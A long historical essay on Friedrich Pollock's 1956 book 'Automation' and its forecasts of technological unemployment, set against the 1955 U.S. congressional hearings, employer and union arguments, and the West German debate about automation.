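# Friedrich Pollock's predictions of technological unemployment in his 1956 study of automation

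## The 1956 study and the question it asked

*Automation* (1956) is a book-length study by the German economist Friedrich Pollock (1894–1970) of what happens to workers when machines take over the control of other machines. It was published in Frankfurt during the long boom after the Second World War. Pollock asked whether automation was a new industrial revolution or only another phase of technical progress, a matter for engineers and plant managers. He thought the answer depended on its economic and social effects, above all on whether the new equipment would put factory and office workers out of work faster than new jobs could absorb them. Economists call that outcome technological unemployment, and Pollock considered it a serious danger. The economist Peter Kalmbach points out that the problem has been under discussion since David Ricardo added a chapter "On Machinery" to the third edition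 of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Pollock was the economist of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the home of the Frankfurt School of Marxist social theory. According to Jacobin's *Friedrich Pollock Is a Crucial Guide to the Rise of Automation* (2023), he came from a family of industrialists of Jewish origin, wrote his thesis on Marx's theory of money and helped to found the Institute in 1923, the year he graduated. He visited the Soviet Union in 1927 and wrote a sober book on its first ten years of economic planning. Philipp Lenhard, who edits his collected writings, told Pirkl (2018), in *»Er hat gesagt, wohin die Reise geht«*, that Pollock's task among the philosophers was always to say where the economy was heading. He went into exile when the Nazis came to power, reached New York in 1934 and did not settle in Frankfurt again until 1950. His exile led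 him to write about factories in Detroit. Frey (2024), in *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia?*, argues that it had put him in touch with the newest American debates, and automation was an American subject. The word had caught on after 1947, when Ford set up an automation department at the urging of its vice-president Del Harder. When Pollock lectured on automation in Munich, in a series published in 1956, his hosts still introduced him as a resident of Los Angeles.

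Pollock expanded the book from a study he had published in 1955 in the collection *Sociologica*. His German subtitle accurately describes it as "materials" for judging the economic and social consequences of automation. One part covers developments up to the end of 1954, the other covers those of 1955, and the English edition's bibliography lists 282 items. Most of the material is American, with a few mentions of other Western countries and the Soviet Union. *On the work of Friedrich Pollock* (2014), a post on the blog The Charnel-House that accompanies a scan of the book, calls it a workmanlike survey of existing studies. The post adds that Pollock never mentions Marx by name but uses Marxian terms such as "relative surplus population" (roughly, workers for whom industry has no present use).

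Pollock relied on other people's evidence, and even in the United States he found figures hard to come by, because employers who feared their workers' reaction concealed how much labour a machine saved. Published figures could therefore understate the losses, though unions arguing their case had reason to cite the most extreme examples they knew. Pollock also presented opposing opinions fairly alongside his own, so a passage about lost jobs may be his own forecast or someone else's claim.

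Pollock's *Automation* appeared in Italian in 1956, in French and English in 1957 and in Japanese in 1958. W. O. Henderson and W. H. Chaloner made the English translation, which Praeger published in New York as *Automation* (1957) and Blackwell published in Oxford as *The Economic and Social Consequences of Automation*. The French *L'Automation* (1957) is an adaptation by Daniel de Coppet, with an extra study by Pierre Rolle and a preface by the sociologist Georges Friedmann. Lenhard told Pirkl that newspapers and radio also covered the book. A completely revised and updated German edition, *Automation*, followed in 1964. Its print count, the seventh to eleventh thousand, implies that about 6,000 German copies had been issued before it. This edition matters for judging Pollock as a forecaster because by 1964 he had eight more years of evidence.

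### What counts as automation

Pollock had trouble finding a definition of automation that everyone would accept, and he sorted the existing ones into three kinds. Frey gives them from the Munich lecture, and the book uses much the same scheme. Some writers held that automation was just a new and confusing name for mechanization, a process as old as the first tools. Others thought the new element was that one machine controlled another. Still others defined automation by what machines took over from people, which in Pollock's account was chiefly the mental work of directing and checking production.

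Pollock offered his own definition of automation as provisional and imperfect. The 1957 English edition defines it as a technique of industrial production, together with a method of handling data, that had come into use since the Second World War. It aims to have machines perform every function that people had performed until then, with the most advanced technical means and within certain economic limits, and to have machines control those machines. The economic limits matter because it is usually technically possible to automate more than a firm can afford.

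If automation is mechanization under a new name, then the long history of mechanization, during which total employment grew, is good evidence about what comes next. If machines now take over control as well, that history is a weaker guide, because minding machines was one of the jobs that earlier generations of displaced workers moved into. *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's findings from a congressional inquiry, took a position between these two views. It accepted that automation was in one sense an old concept, but said it was "clearly wrong" to dismiss automation as nothing more than an extension of mechanization.

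According to Frey, Pollock justified the new word less by any technical wonder than by automation's radical consequences for society, namely high levels of mass unemployment. But whether automation has that consequence is in dispute, so a reader who accepts the word on those grounds has already half accepted the forecast. The technical part of his definition avoids this problem, because a reader can agree that machines do the work and other machines control them without assuming anything about what happens to the workers.

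Boring a cylinder in an engine block shows the difference between hand work, mechanization and automation. With hand tools, a worker supplies the force and guides the cut. Mechanization gives him a power-driven boring machine, but he still clamps the block in place, starts the cut, measures the hole, and notices when the tool has worn and adjusts it. Under automation, a conveyor moves the block into position, a gauge measures the hole, and a signal from the gauge resets the tool. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report called this automatic correction the feedback principle and suggested that it was the essential element in modern automation. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's wartime anti-aircraft device used the same principle, and Pollock traced a line of development from that device to the electronic computer.

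The best-known plant of the time was Ford's at River Rouge in Detroit. According to a newspaper article of March 1956, *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, a line of giant machines there turned rough castings into 5,500 finished engine blocks a day with a handful of operators. Conveyors and hoists linked the machines, and one witness before Congress thought "automation" meant only this automatic handling of parts. That is not quite enough to meet Pollock's definition. If the equipment only moves the block and men still do the gauging and correcting, the line is close to the border between automation and mechanization.

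Office computers count as automation under that distinction. In a mechanized payroll office, a clerk keys the hours into an adding machine, multiplies them by the wage rate, looks up the deductions and decides what to do next. A computer takes in the hours for the whole workforce and goes through those steps by itself, because the program in its memory fixes their order. It replaces the clerk's control over the sequence as well as her arithmetic. This is why Pollock included data handling in his definition, and why the congressional inquiry covered office work along with metalworking and chemicals. Office computers also made the question of jobs much larger, because clerical workers, who did the routine bookkeeping, filing, payroll and billing, were one of the groups that had grown while machines reduced the number of factory workers.

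### Displacement and compensation

Displacement is the loss of particular jobs because a machine now does the work. A displaced worker may find another job, perhaps in the same plant, so displacement does not always lead to unemployment. Economists call the creation of these other jobs compensation. Technological unemployment arises when compensation is too small or too slow to offset displacement.

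For example, Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American unions, told a congressional committee in October 1955 about an automatic engine-block line. According to *AUTOMATION*, an article in Time magazine, 41 workers on the line did a job that had once required 117. Output per worker had risen by a factor of 117 ÷ 41, or about 2.85. If the crew grows in proportion to output, the line needs 41 workers for every multiple of the old output. The last column of the table assumes that everyone had worked a 40-hour week.

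| Output compared with before | Workers needed on the line | Workers who must find work elsewhere | Week that would keep all 117 on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41 | 76 | 14 hours |
| Doubled | 82 | 35 | 28 hours |
| 2.85 times | 117 | 0 | 40 hours |

So even if the firm sells twice as many engines as before, 35 of the original 117 workers have to find work elsewhere. The assumption about the crew is generous, because a firm can often run an automatic line faster without adding workers in proportion. If engine output grows by 5 percent a year, it also takes about 14 years to double and more than 21 years to reach 2.85 times its old level, while the new line displaces workers as soon as it runs. The calculation shows how many jobs the rest of the economy has to provide for these workers, but it doesn't show that any of them end up unemployed.

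Lower prices are the most familiar way automation can compensate for the jobs it removes. Automation lowers the cost of each unit, competition pushes the price down, and people buy more. Time reported that Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, said a 1955 car built at 1955 wages with the tools of 1908 would cost well over $65,000, and asked how many jobs there would then be in Detroit. This mechanism is powerful over half a century and a whole industry, but much weaker on a single production line. Suppose that wages on the engine-block line had made up 20 percent of the price of a block. Reuther's figures imply a 65 percent cut in that wage bill, which allows a price cut of at most 13 percent, before the firm has paid for its machines. Sales would then have to rise by 185 percent to keep all 117 workers. In most cases, buyers instead spend part of the saving on other things, and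 the new jobs appear in the trades that supply them.

Automation also creates jobs designing, building, installing and maintaining the machines. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report pointed to the makers of transfer machinery, which carries parts from one machine tool to the next, and to the hundreds of electronics companies that had sprung up across the country. But if output stays the same and pay is similar, these jobs can employ only some of the displaced workers. A firm that wants only to cut costs has no reason to buy machines unless they cost less over their working life than the wages they save, and that cost includes the wages of the people who build and repair them. Machine-building can employ more of the displaced when the firms buying the machines are expanding, as many are in a boom.

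If the firm does not lower its price, it keeps the saving as profit. When the firm or its shareholders invest that profit in new plant, they employ builders at first and operatives later. If they leave the money idle, it creates no jobs, so this channel depends on whether businessmen see anything worth investing in. It also draws on the same saving as the price channel, so counting both in full in an argument for compensation would count the same dollars twice.

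The effect of new products is harder to quantify, and it may matter most in the long run. Some goods can be made only by automatic processes. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report cited polyethylene, which is made at extremely high pressure with precise timing and with workers kept at a distance, and the colour television tube, which has hundreds of thousands of separate dots. Factories for such goods employ people without displacing anyone on an older line. The committee doubted that they would employ many, since the newest industries tend to start out highly automated, and it warned against assuming that their growth would absorb everyone the older industries let go. It put more weight on the repairmen, garage mechanics and salesmen who make a living from the products once people own them.

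Shorter hours, by contrast, spread the existing work over more people and need no extra sales. With output doubled, a 28-hour week would keep all 117 workers on the engine-block line. Their weekly pay would hold steady only if the hourly wage rose by 43 percent. That raise would be affordable, as each hour of work now yields 2.85 times as many blocks, but it would come out of the saving that might otherwise have gone into lower prices or new investment. Over the long run, shorter hours have done much to preserve employment. In Germany, Frey notes, annual working hours per head of the population fell from around 1,500 under the Empire to around 1,200 in 1925 and below 700 in about 2000, while the employment rate in 2000 was almost the same as in 1925.

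## Pollock's case that automation would leave workers without jobs

Pollock accepted that compensation could work in the long run. In the conclusion of the 1964 edition, he wrote that nobody seriously doubted that the market, helped by the social and economic policies that practically every industrial state used by then, could eventually re-employ displaced workers and raise the general standard of living. His forecast concerned the transition. If governments left automation to the market, he argued, millions of people would face sacrifices they were no longer willing to make, and the economic destruction might far exceed that of the Depression of the 1930s. He added that American economic history gives a false impression of smooth progress, because earlier generations of workers had neither the will nor the power to resist the hardships of such adjustments.

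Unemployment can stay high even if every displaced worker eventually finds a new job. The number of people out of work depends on how many lose their jobs each year and how long they take to find another. Suppose automation displaces 1.2 million people a year, or 2 percent of a workforce of 60 million. If they take six months on average to find new work, about 600,000 are unemployed at any moment, or 1 percent of the workforce. If they take two years, the number is 2.4 million, or 4 percent. Pollock expected unemployment to keep growing, which requires displacement to speed up or the search for work to get longer, and he gave reasons to expect both.

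### Displacement in the middle of a boom

Pollock expected machines to take over more and more of the work of carrying out instructions, in offices as well as factories, and many occupations to disappear. The Charnel-House points out that he forecast rising technological unemployment in industry at a time when the long boom had made most observers optimistic.

Pollock argued in the 1956 edition that much of the mental work usually regarded as productive needs only the sort of decision a computer makes by following fixed rules. A payroll clerk may be highly intelligent, but looking up a deduction and applying it takes little of that intelligence. He was responding to a common reassurance in the 1950s that computers were "hopeless idiots", incapable of original thought, and he replied that most people share this limitation. His forecast therefore didn't depend on whether computers can really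 think. In 1964 he called that question idle, since the answer depends on what one means by thinking.

Pollock had to explain why mass unemployment had not appeared by the time he wrote. He pointed out that displaced workers were still finding jobs in the same firm or elsewhere, and that the growing electronics industry was hiring many people. Both facts are examples of compensation, so an optimist could cite them too, and the dispute is over whether these conditions would last.

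Pollock had some reason to think that employment in electronics would not keep growing. Employment in a firm that makes equipment depends on how much its customers install each year, which can fall even while the amount in use is still rising. If 10,000 offices each buy a computer over ten years, the makers build an average of 1,000 a year. Once every office has one, the makers need to build only about 500 replacements a year if each machine lasts twenty years. New uses for computers could keep orders high for much longer.

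Employers' secrecy about the labour they saved doesn't explain why national unemployment stayed low, because the workers they laid off would still have turned up at the unemployment office.

Pollock rejected the widespread belief that automation would regulate its own pace. He argued in 1956 that the dangers to the economy would get worse if only the self-interest of each firm governed how automation spread. A firm deciding whether to automate considers the wages it will save, but not what long unemployment costs the worker, the town or the government. He also didn't think any country could turn back, because the arms race rewarded whichever country had the most advanced technology.

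By 1964 Pollock was more impressed by the speed of technical progress than he had been in 1956. He complained that social scientists often did not know what engineers had already achieved and so underestimated the consequences, while leading engineers clung to outdated economics. He reported the view of the director of the computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that computers were about as developed as the motor car had been in 1913. He described the first "learning machines". A draughts program of this kind records every game and avoids the moves that led to defeat, whereas an ordinary one plays by the rules and moves in its memory and keeps making the same mistakes. Norbert Wiener had described a learning program that regularly beat its programmer until the programmer learned more about the game and began to win some games.

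Such programs weakened the assurance that computers could do only what someone had already worked out for them. But Pollock also relied on enthusiasts' predictions about what would come next. He quoted Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Pollock himself was more cautious, writing that it was still quite uncertain how far learning machines could go.

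### Why he doubted that new jobs would make up the loss

In 1956 Pollock expected the range of original mental work to shrink, but he could not imagine people losing their monopoly on designing new machines, maintaining existing ones and supervising at least the most important control stations. Automation itself creates this work, so it could still replace some of the jobs it eliminated. In the 1964 edition he reprinted the passage but withdrew the claim. He wrote that the computer had broken the human monopoly on designing new and better machines. In the fully automatic factory, which by then existed, computers and their auxiliary equipment maintained the machines and ran many of the important control stations.

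This retraction made his forecast much more pessimistic, but it proves less than it seems to. People lose their monopoly on design or repair as soon as a computer does some of the work, yet most designers and repairmen may keep their jobs, and if the computer makes design cheaper, firms may order more of it. To rule out these occupations as a source of replacement jobs, Pollock would have had to show that employment in them was falling, or at least growing more slowly than the new machines were eliminating jobs.

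Pollock also doubted that people would have the money to buy what automatic factories produced. He repeated a saying of the time that machines could do everything in the economy that people do, except buy the products, and added that in certain phases of technical progress machines tend to deprive many people of purchasing power for long periods. The argument is incomplete, because the wages a firm saves still reach its customers or its owners, and total demand falls only if they leave the money idle. Displaced workers would have spent nearly all of that money, but owners might spend less of it.

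Pollock held that automation unavoidably creates very large excess capacity and so makes the economy less stable. An automatic production line costs almost as much to keep idle as to run, and it pays for itself only at high output. Suppose three firms each sell a million units a year, and each installs a line that must make 1.5 million to pay for itself. Together they can now make 4.5 million units for a market that buys 3 million, so a third of their capacity is idle. They can cut prices in the hope of selling more, but none of them has much reason to build another factory. If this happens in many industries at once, profits pile up instead of being invested in ways that would create jobs for displaced workers.

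Pollock expected the largest companies to survive this best. He thought automation sped up the growth of ever larger enterprises, cartels and trusts. Small and medium-sized firms had sometimes served as a buffer in earlier crises, but he thought they could no longer hold out, even with government help. Their loss would weaken compensation, because workers displaced from large plants had often been able to look for work at smaller ones.

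Pollock made his firmest statement on whether new jobs would make up for those lost in the summing-up of the 1964 edition. He wrote that all the recent studies had clearly shown that automation did not create a surplus of new jobs, and that it added substantially to the displacement already caused by mechanization and other kinds of rationalization. This contradicts the popular claim that automation creates more jobs than it removes, but it leaves open how many displaced workers find jobs unrelated to automation. Pollock went further in the same summing-up and described a growing army of unemployed as one of the tendencies of modern industrial society, though he gave no date or unemployment rate.

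### A small trained group and everyone else

Pollock forecast skills polarization, a split between a small, highly trained group and a large group with little skill. He based this forecast on how easily employers could replace people. He expected the number of people the economy could not readily replace to keep shrinking, and their power to grow accordingly. In the 1956 edition he described a new "labour aristocracy" with close ties to management. Everyone else would have to get by on so-called services, and he thought the distance between the two groups might come to resemble conditions in ancient Egypt.

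The comparison is extravagant, but the forecast behind it, that displaced workers would end up in poor jobs, is more specific than Pollock's forecast of mass unemployment and doesn't depend on it. If the machinists and clerks who lost their jobs all found lower-paid work cleaning offices or waiting tables, compensation would have succeeded in the narrow sense that they were employed, but society would still have been divided as Pollock predicted.

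Pollock wrote in 1964 that automation would probably make the remaining work in factories and offices even emptier than before. People would find less satisfaction in their work, care less about anything outside their immediate interests and live for the distraction of the moment, which would make them easier to manipulate.

The French sociologist Georges Friedmann, whom Pollock quoted at length, saw a new ruling class of technicians and bureaucrats, and expected everyone else to be too used to the system and too apathetic to resist. Pollock agreed about the ruling group but thought that people in the large industrial countries would fight bitterly against years of hardship, even if economists assured them that the market would put everything right in the end. This is hard to reconcile with the apathy Friedmann described, and Pollock did not resolve the tension. One possible answer is that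 people made passive by boring work would still fight when they lost it.

Pollock already feared for democracy in 1956. He called a market society under automation a very uncertain basis for a free social order, and warned that an authoritarian system might become unavoidable even before automation was complete. The 1964 edition tied this fear to a specific tool, a computer model of the electorate. A group of researchers working for the Democratic Party built it before the 1960 American presidential election, using 85,000 questionnaires that pollsters had collected between 1952 and 1958. The model was meant to predict how different types of voter would respond to a campaign that had not yet happened, whereas an opinion poll records what people think on one day.

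One of the simulation's tasks was to estimate the effect of John F. Kennedy's Catholicism. The researchers concluded that he would lose some groups of voters over it whatever he did and gain others, so he might as well discuss it openly. Pollock reported a correlation of 0.83 between the simulation and how people voted on the religious question, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers said they could not tell how much their work had influenced the campaign, only that its strategy largely matched their conclusions. Pollock considered the objection that rival parties could buy the same service and cancel each other out. He replied that voters would still be choosing between images designed to please them, and that a totalitarian group might one day monopolize the technique.

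Pollock argued that automation would make workers easier to govern as well as easier to replace. He wrote that the shocks following a hasty and unplanned introduction of automation could clear the way for a new tyranny, but that personal freedom need not perish. His argument does not show that automation leads to dictatorship, and he did not claim that it must.

### Lasting unemployment and its remedies

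The unemployment Pollock feared would be partly structural, meaning that it would last whatever the level of demand, because the available workers did not suit the jobs on offer. This follows from his account of skills: if the economy needs ever fewer people and needs them to have rare qualifications, a dismissed machine operator cannot simply fill the next vacancy. But his argument about buying power and idle factories describes a shortage of demand, which a government can treat by spending more. Pollock did not distinguish the two problems, although they call for different remedies.

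He weighed four measures for which American unions were campaigning by the mid-1950s:

- The state and the employer should take responsibility for every worker dismissed because of automation.
- Older workers should retire gradually on pensions.
- Public works should employ people who had lost their jobs.
- Hours should fall while wages stayed the same.

Looking after each dismissed worker could ease a mismatch of skills if it included training and help in finding a job. Public works address a shortage of demand but do little to prepare a clerk for a technician's job. The other two measures, a shorter week and earlier retirement, reduce the supply of labour, and each works only once. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 36 spreads the same work over 11 percent more people. Lowering the retirement age from 65 to 62 removes about 7 percent of a workforce spread evenly between the ages of 20 and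 65. If automation caused a net loss of 2 percent of jobs each year, the shorter week would offset it for about five years and earlier retirement for a little over three.

Pollock did not say which measure would work best in a capitalist economy. He thought it depended on the scale at which governments and firms used the measures, how they combined them, and the economic and political state of the United States and the world. But he wrote that improvised, unsystematic steps would probably help very little.

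Pollock was firmest about the remedy, writing that in principle only a planned economy could deal rationally with the problems that automation creates. He wrote that sentence in 1955 and kept it in 1964, with a note giving the date. He also left unchanged his closing hope that, under a comprehensive long-term programme, the second industrial revolution could lead to a more reasonable social order. In such a society, automation would free workers for tasks that had so far been short of labour, and people could make good use of their shorter hours.

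According to Philipp Lenhard in his interview with Pirkl, Pollock was occupied all his life with how to put a socialist planned economy into practice. In a biographical sketch that The Charnel-House reprints, the historian Rolf Wiggershaus writes that Pollock's book on the Soviet Union showed planners starting with absurdly inadequate plans that only gradually became more realistic. Pollock blamed such failures chiefly on planners getting too little information too late, especially if they wanted to take account of what consumers preferred. He believed that the computer had removed this obstacle. Large companies already used computers to plan production and sales, and in 1964 he could also point to the four-year plans France had been drawing up since 1946.

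Fast computers do not determine who chooses a plan's goals, or give a factory manager a reason to report his capacity honestly. Pollock said that his conclusion was not the place to discuss details such as how far to centralize decisions or whether to keep a kind of market for consumers. He did discuss a proposal by the British engineer Arnold Tustin to steady the economy through feedback, correcting each swing while it was still small, as a gauge corrects a machine tool. Pollock added that this could work only if a society resolved to act on the results of the calculation, and that the society would then have to set aside much of the market.

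## The optimists' case and the unions' position

The American employers who testified to Congress in October 1955 saw no need to set aside the market. Between 14 and 28 October, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report held nine days of hearings on automation in factories, railways, telephone companies and offices. It heard 27 witnesses, of whom thirteen came from companies or trade associations, including Ford, General Electric and the Pennsylvania Railroad, and six came from unions. The other eight included scientists, economists and the Secretary of Labor, James P. Mitchell, though the subcommittee's report quotes him only as praising the hearings. No witness opposed automation, but they disagreed about how many people it would hurt and whether those people would find new work in a prosperous economy without further help.

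### Why employers expected more jobs

Ralph Cordiner, the president of General Electric, set out the employers' case in detail, and the company's staff magazine printed a digest of it (General Electric 1955). Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel had made a similar argument in a speech that February. The free-market Foundation for Economic Education published an extract from the speech as *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (FEE 1955).

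Fairless called automation "evolution—not revolution". He cited a flour mill that Oliver Evans built near Philadelphia in 1784, where water-powered conveyors carried the grain through every stage of grinding, and the household thermostat, which had long used feedback to run a furnace. He said that between 1939 and 1953 the American population grew by 22 percent, the number of jobs by 35 percent and the number of manufacturing jobs by 73 percent, and he attributed the job growth chiefly to mechanization. Starting in 1939 favors his case, because the Depression had not ended and millions of Americans were still out of work. The figures do show that employment can rise alongside mechanization, but Pollock accepted that compensation could work in the long run, and they don't resolve his doubts about the transition.

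Fairless also cited a poll of more than a thousand factory workers, who favoured more new machines by about three to one but opposed more automation by three to two. He took this to mean that only the word "automation" frightened them. They may instead have wanted better machines to operate but not machines that needed no operator.

His examples from particular industries look less reassuring over other periods. Gabriel Kolko gave figures for the years after the war in *The CIO Faces Automation* (1955), an article for the socialist magazine Dissent.

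| Industry | Fairless's evidence | Figures in Kolko |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 159,000 more operators in 1950 than in 1940, a rise of 79 percent | About 17,000 operating jobs lost to mechanization in 1954, according to a union president |
| Oil refining | A "mild decline" in employment | Output up 22 percent from 1948 to April 1954, production workers down from 147,000 to 137,000 |
| Electrical goods | Employment in electrical machinery more than trebled from 1939 to 1953 | Electronics output up 275 percent from 1947 to 1953, employment up 40 percent |

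The optimists and the unions can both be right. The number of telephone operators rises as long as traffic grows faster than dialling saves labour, and falls once it grows more slowly. In electronics, output rose to 3.75 times its earlier level in six years, while the workforce grew by 40 percent. That added many jobs, but an industry whose output per worker grows that fast needs very large growth in sales to keep hiring.

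Cordiner dealt more directly with the fear that automation would come too quickly. He said that automatic equipment is hard to design and that a firm risks a lot of money on it and must first find a wide and steady market. He added that General Electric seldom put anyone out of work through an improvement, because normal turnover absorbed the change. In the previous year it had hired about 40,000 people to replace those who had quit, retired, died or left for other reasons unrelated to lack of work. With 230,000 employees, it could therefore have cut its workforce by about 17 percent in a year without dismissing anyone.

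This is a good answer to the fear of sudden mass dismissals, at least at a large company. But turnover protects only people who already have jobs. If a firm doesn't replace a retiring machinist, the person who loses out may be a school-leaver who never appears in any count of displaced workers. The labour force was growing by more than 750,000 people a year, and the subcommittee wrote that it would have to greatly revise its appraisal of automation if these newcomers' chances were getting worse.

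Cordiner's three brakes also fail to answer Pollock's objection that a firm ignores what unemployment costs the worker and the town, because all three are costs or difficulties for the firm. Competition weakens the brakes, too. Fairless himself said that a business whose rivals could undersell it was "on the way out" unless it recovered quickly. Kolko cited an estimate that sales of automatic metal-cutting equipment would grow sevenfold, from $120 million in 1954 to $840 million in 1960.

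Cordiner expected a shortage of workers. His company forecast that by 1965 the United States would require 40 percent more goods and services but have only 14 percent more people in the labour force. Output per worker would have to rise by about 23 percent, or roughly 2 percent a year. If it rose by 3 percent a year instead, the same output would require only about 4 percent more workers, and nearly 9 percent of the enlarged labour force would not be needed. So his forecast supports optimism only if demand keeps up with the output that automation makes possible.

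He thought it would, partly because automation made goods cheaper. The price of General Electric's automatic washing machine fell from $394.95 in 1950 to $279.95 in 1955. As people grew richer, they also spent more on services, which took 36 cents of the consumer's dollar in 1955, up from 31 cents in 1947. Cordiner even thought that industry might struggle to meet demand in the 1970s with a 40-hour week.

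Pollock doubted that people would have the money to buy so much, but the optimists had solid evidence against this. Fairless cited a study by Allen W. Rucker of American manufacturing from 1914 to 1947, in which output per hour rose by 161 percent and real wages by 157 percent. Kolko's figures agree with this, since employees' pay had stayed close to 59 percent of private national income for three decades, although he also noted that the poorer half of earners had seen their share of money income fall from 26.8 percent in 1910 to 21 percent in 1952. Pollock, however, was writing about certain phases of technical progress, and an average over 33 years may not reveal a bad decade such as the Depression, which falls within Rucker's period.

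Pollock expected the high fixed costs of automatic plants to lead to excess capacity and a less stable economy. Cordiner argued that these costs would steady employment, because managers with expensive machines to keep busy would plan further ahead, market their goods better and go on investing through temporary dips in sales. His argument is plausible for a mild dip in a growing market. But in a serious slump a firm can't keep its line running for long without customers, and if it cuts prices to find them, it takes sales from its rivals.

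Cordiner's example of better jobs was the computing section at his company's jet engine plant in Evendale, Ohio. When the plant installed an IBM computer in 1952, about 30 young women did calculations by hand. Three years later the section had more than tripled in size. About 20 women still calculated by hand, another 40 worked as programmers with more training and higher pay, and about 50 men analysed problems, wrote programs and ran the night shifts.

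Evendale is a favourable case for the optimists, because much of what the computer did was work that nobody would have paid people to do. One turbine calculation took the machine up to an hour and would have taken between one and three years by hand. In a payroll office, by contrast, the number of payslips depends on the number of employees, and a faster machine doesn't increase it. Pollock was worried about payroll clerks, while the Evendale programmers would have belonged to the small trained group whose rise he predicted.

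### What the subcommittee recommended

The Joint Committee on the Economic Report shared much of the employers' optimism. Its subcommittee found that automation would directly involve only a "relatively small, although conspicuous, fraction" of the labour force, and would have little effect on most people in trade, finance, entertainment and government. Its list of unaffected workers included shipping clerks, which is surprising because the hearings had covered office work. Even a small fraction can be many people. If automation reached a fifth of the workforce and eliminated a quarter of the jobs there, 5 percent of all workers would need new jobs.

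The subcommittee qualified its optimism. Automation was arriving at a time of high employment, and it warned that a significant recession could greatly magnify the pains of adjustment. Some towns were already suffering. Witnesses told the subcommittee that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, and it partly blamed the switch to diesel locomotives for persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania. It was also concerned that middle-aged workers' skills might suddenly become obsolete. The subcommittee therefore did consider the problem of transition, which Pollock thought the optimists neglected.

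The subcommittee was most disturbed by a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, on which the witnesses were almost unanimous. The engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, said that too few people were entering these fields. A. V. Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, thought the problem began in high schools, which paid too little to attract people who could teach science. Such a shortage is encouraging for anyone with the right training, but it also fits Pollock's forecast of skills polarization, since a country can have too few engineers and too many machine operators at the same time.

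The subcommittee mainly recommended keeping the economy prosperous, so that people who lost their jobs would be in demand elsewhere. It saw no need for broad new economic legislation because the Employment Act of 1946 already covered the goal of high employment. It asked governments to expand secondary and higher education, draw up programmes for towns with persistent unemployment, and make the public employment service better at placing middle-aged and highly skilled workers. It said firms should count the costs of displacement and retraining against the savings from automation, and consider business conditions when timing their investments. This partly answered Pollock's complaint about the costs that firms ignore, but the subcommittee proposed no law to make firms pay them, so a company could still ignore them.

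### Reuther and the CIO

Walter Reuther wanted the government to do much more. In February 1955, the day before Fairless gave his speech, Reuther told the full Joint Committee that electronic controls would one day run "entire plants, offices or departments". According to Time, he warned of "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression" if the country did not plan for the change. Yet he and the other union leaders who testified at the October hearings supported automation. The subcommittee noted that they valued it for reducing drudgery and raising living standards, and rejected the charge that organized labour was blocking progress.

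At its last convention before Kolko wrote, Reuther's federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), called it an illusion to hope that building the new machines would create enough work. It said that such jobs would not compensate "to any substantial degree" for those lost in the industries using the machines. Pollock took much the same view.

The CIO's most immediate answer was a guaranteed annual wage. Under the car workers' union's original proposal, an employer would top up state unemployment benefits so that a dismissed worker with at least two years' service received the equivalent of full pay for a year. Reuther argued that this would maintain purchasing power during the transition. Early in 1954, a fifth of the people drawing state benefits had used them up after 26 weeks, so the plan would have helped. But Kolko pointed out that it offered nothing to people who had not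 yet found a job. It might even make their search harder, because a company could buy another machine to avoid hiring someone it might later have to support. One CIO staff member admitted privately that the guarantee might be no more than glorified severance pay.

The CIO also wanted public works, better social security, higher minimum wages, more progressive taxes and general wage increases, so that consumption could keep up with output. Kolko considered these demands more important than the annual wage, but complained that the CIO had not explained how it would get them adopted. He also doubted that a shorter week would spread work, because people might use the free hours to take a second job. Rubber workers in Akron, Ohio, had worked six-hour shifts for nearly two decades, and a third of the industry's workers there held two jobs, often both in rubber plants.

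Pollock agreed with Reuther about the danger and much of its cause. Both men wanted the benefits of automation, thought the market would handle the transition badly, and cited the Depression as a warning. They disagreed about what planning meant. Reuther asked the government to support demand and employers to guarantee incomes, in an economy that would remain mostly private. Pollock meant a planned economy and expected little from piecemeal measures.

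### Revolution or evolution in West Germany

Reuther's ideas soon reached West German trade unionists. In *Zeitschriften-Spiegel*, a survey of periodicals, Walter Fabian (1955) recommended an article by Reuther on automation and the American unions' response to it. Fabian wrote that people were already calling automation "the second industrial revolution" and urged the unions to work out an international strategy.

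In *Zauberschlüssel zu einem Zukunftsparadies der Menschheit*, a dissertation on how the two German states debated automation, Schwarz (2015) writes that whether West Germans spoke of a revolution depended largely on their politics. The Social Democrats adopted the term. They wanted to look like a modern party that had left class struggle behind, but they also had to consider the fears of their strong trade-union wing.

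Carlo Schmid, one of the party's leading intellectuals, relied on Pollock's book in his speech to its Munich congress in July 1956. He borrowed, almost word for word, Pollock's picture of a future control room where a single employee can read the newspaper because the equipment needs him only in exceptional cases. Schmid warned that firms would use automation to save wages, and he called for planning to prevent mass unemployment and maintain purchasing power. His planners would forecast the need for goods, guide young people's choice of career, prepare useful public works and guarantee an annual wage, as the American unions wanted. He distinguished this from a "command economy" and said that either the cartels or the democratic state would plan in any case.

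Schmid's colleague Leo Brandt feared that unemployment among assembly-line and office workers could lead to a violent repeat of the nineteenth-century weavers' revolts. But he thought automation suited mainly the mass production of consumer goods, and he expected the firms that built the equipment to need skilled workers. So even those who spoke of revolution disagreed about how much of the economy automation would reach.

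Alexander Elbrächter, a member of parliament for the conservative German Party, told the Bundestag in February 1957 that automation was a natural evolution. The Association of German Engineers also disliked talk of revolution. Its speakers and writers expected workers to change jobs and pointed out that West Germany had full employment and too few workers. The production engineer Carl Martin Dolezalek repeated Cordiner's argument that high fixed costs would stabilize the economy. He also adopted the French economist Jean Fourastié's theory that workers would move from industry into services, where technical progress could not raise productivity. Schwarz finds the claim about services surprising, because office automation was a common topic at the time. Another engineer, Siegfried Kettner, wrote in 1956 that firms would have to automate some office work, since faster production created more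 paperwork.

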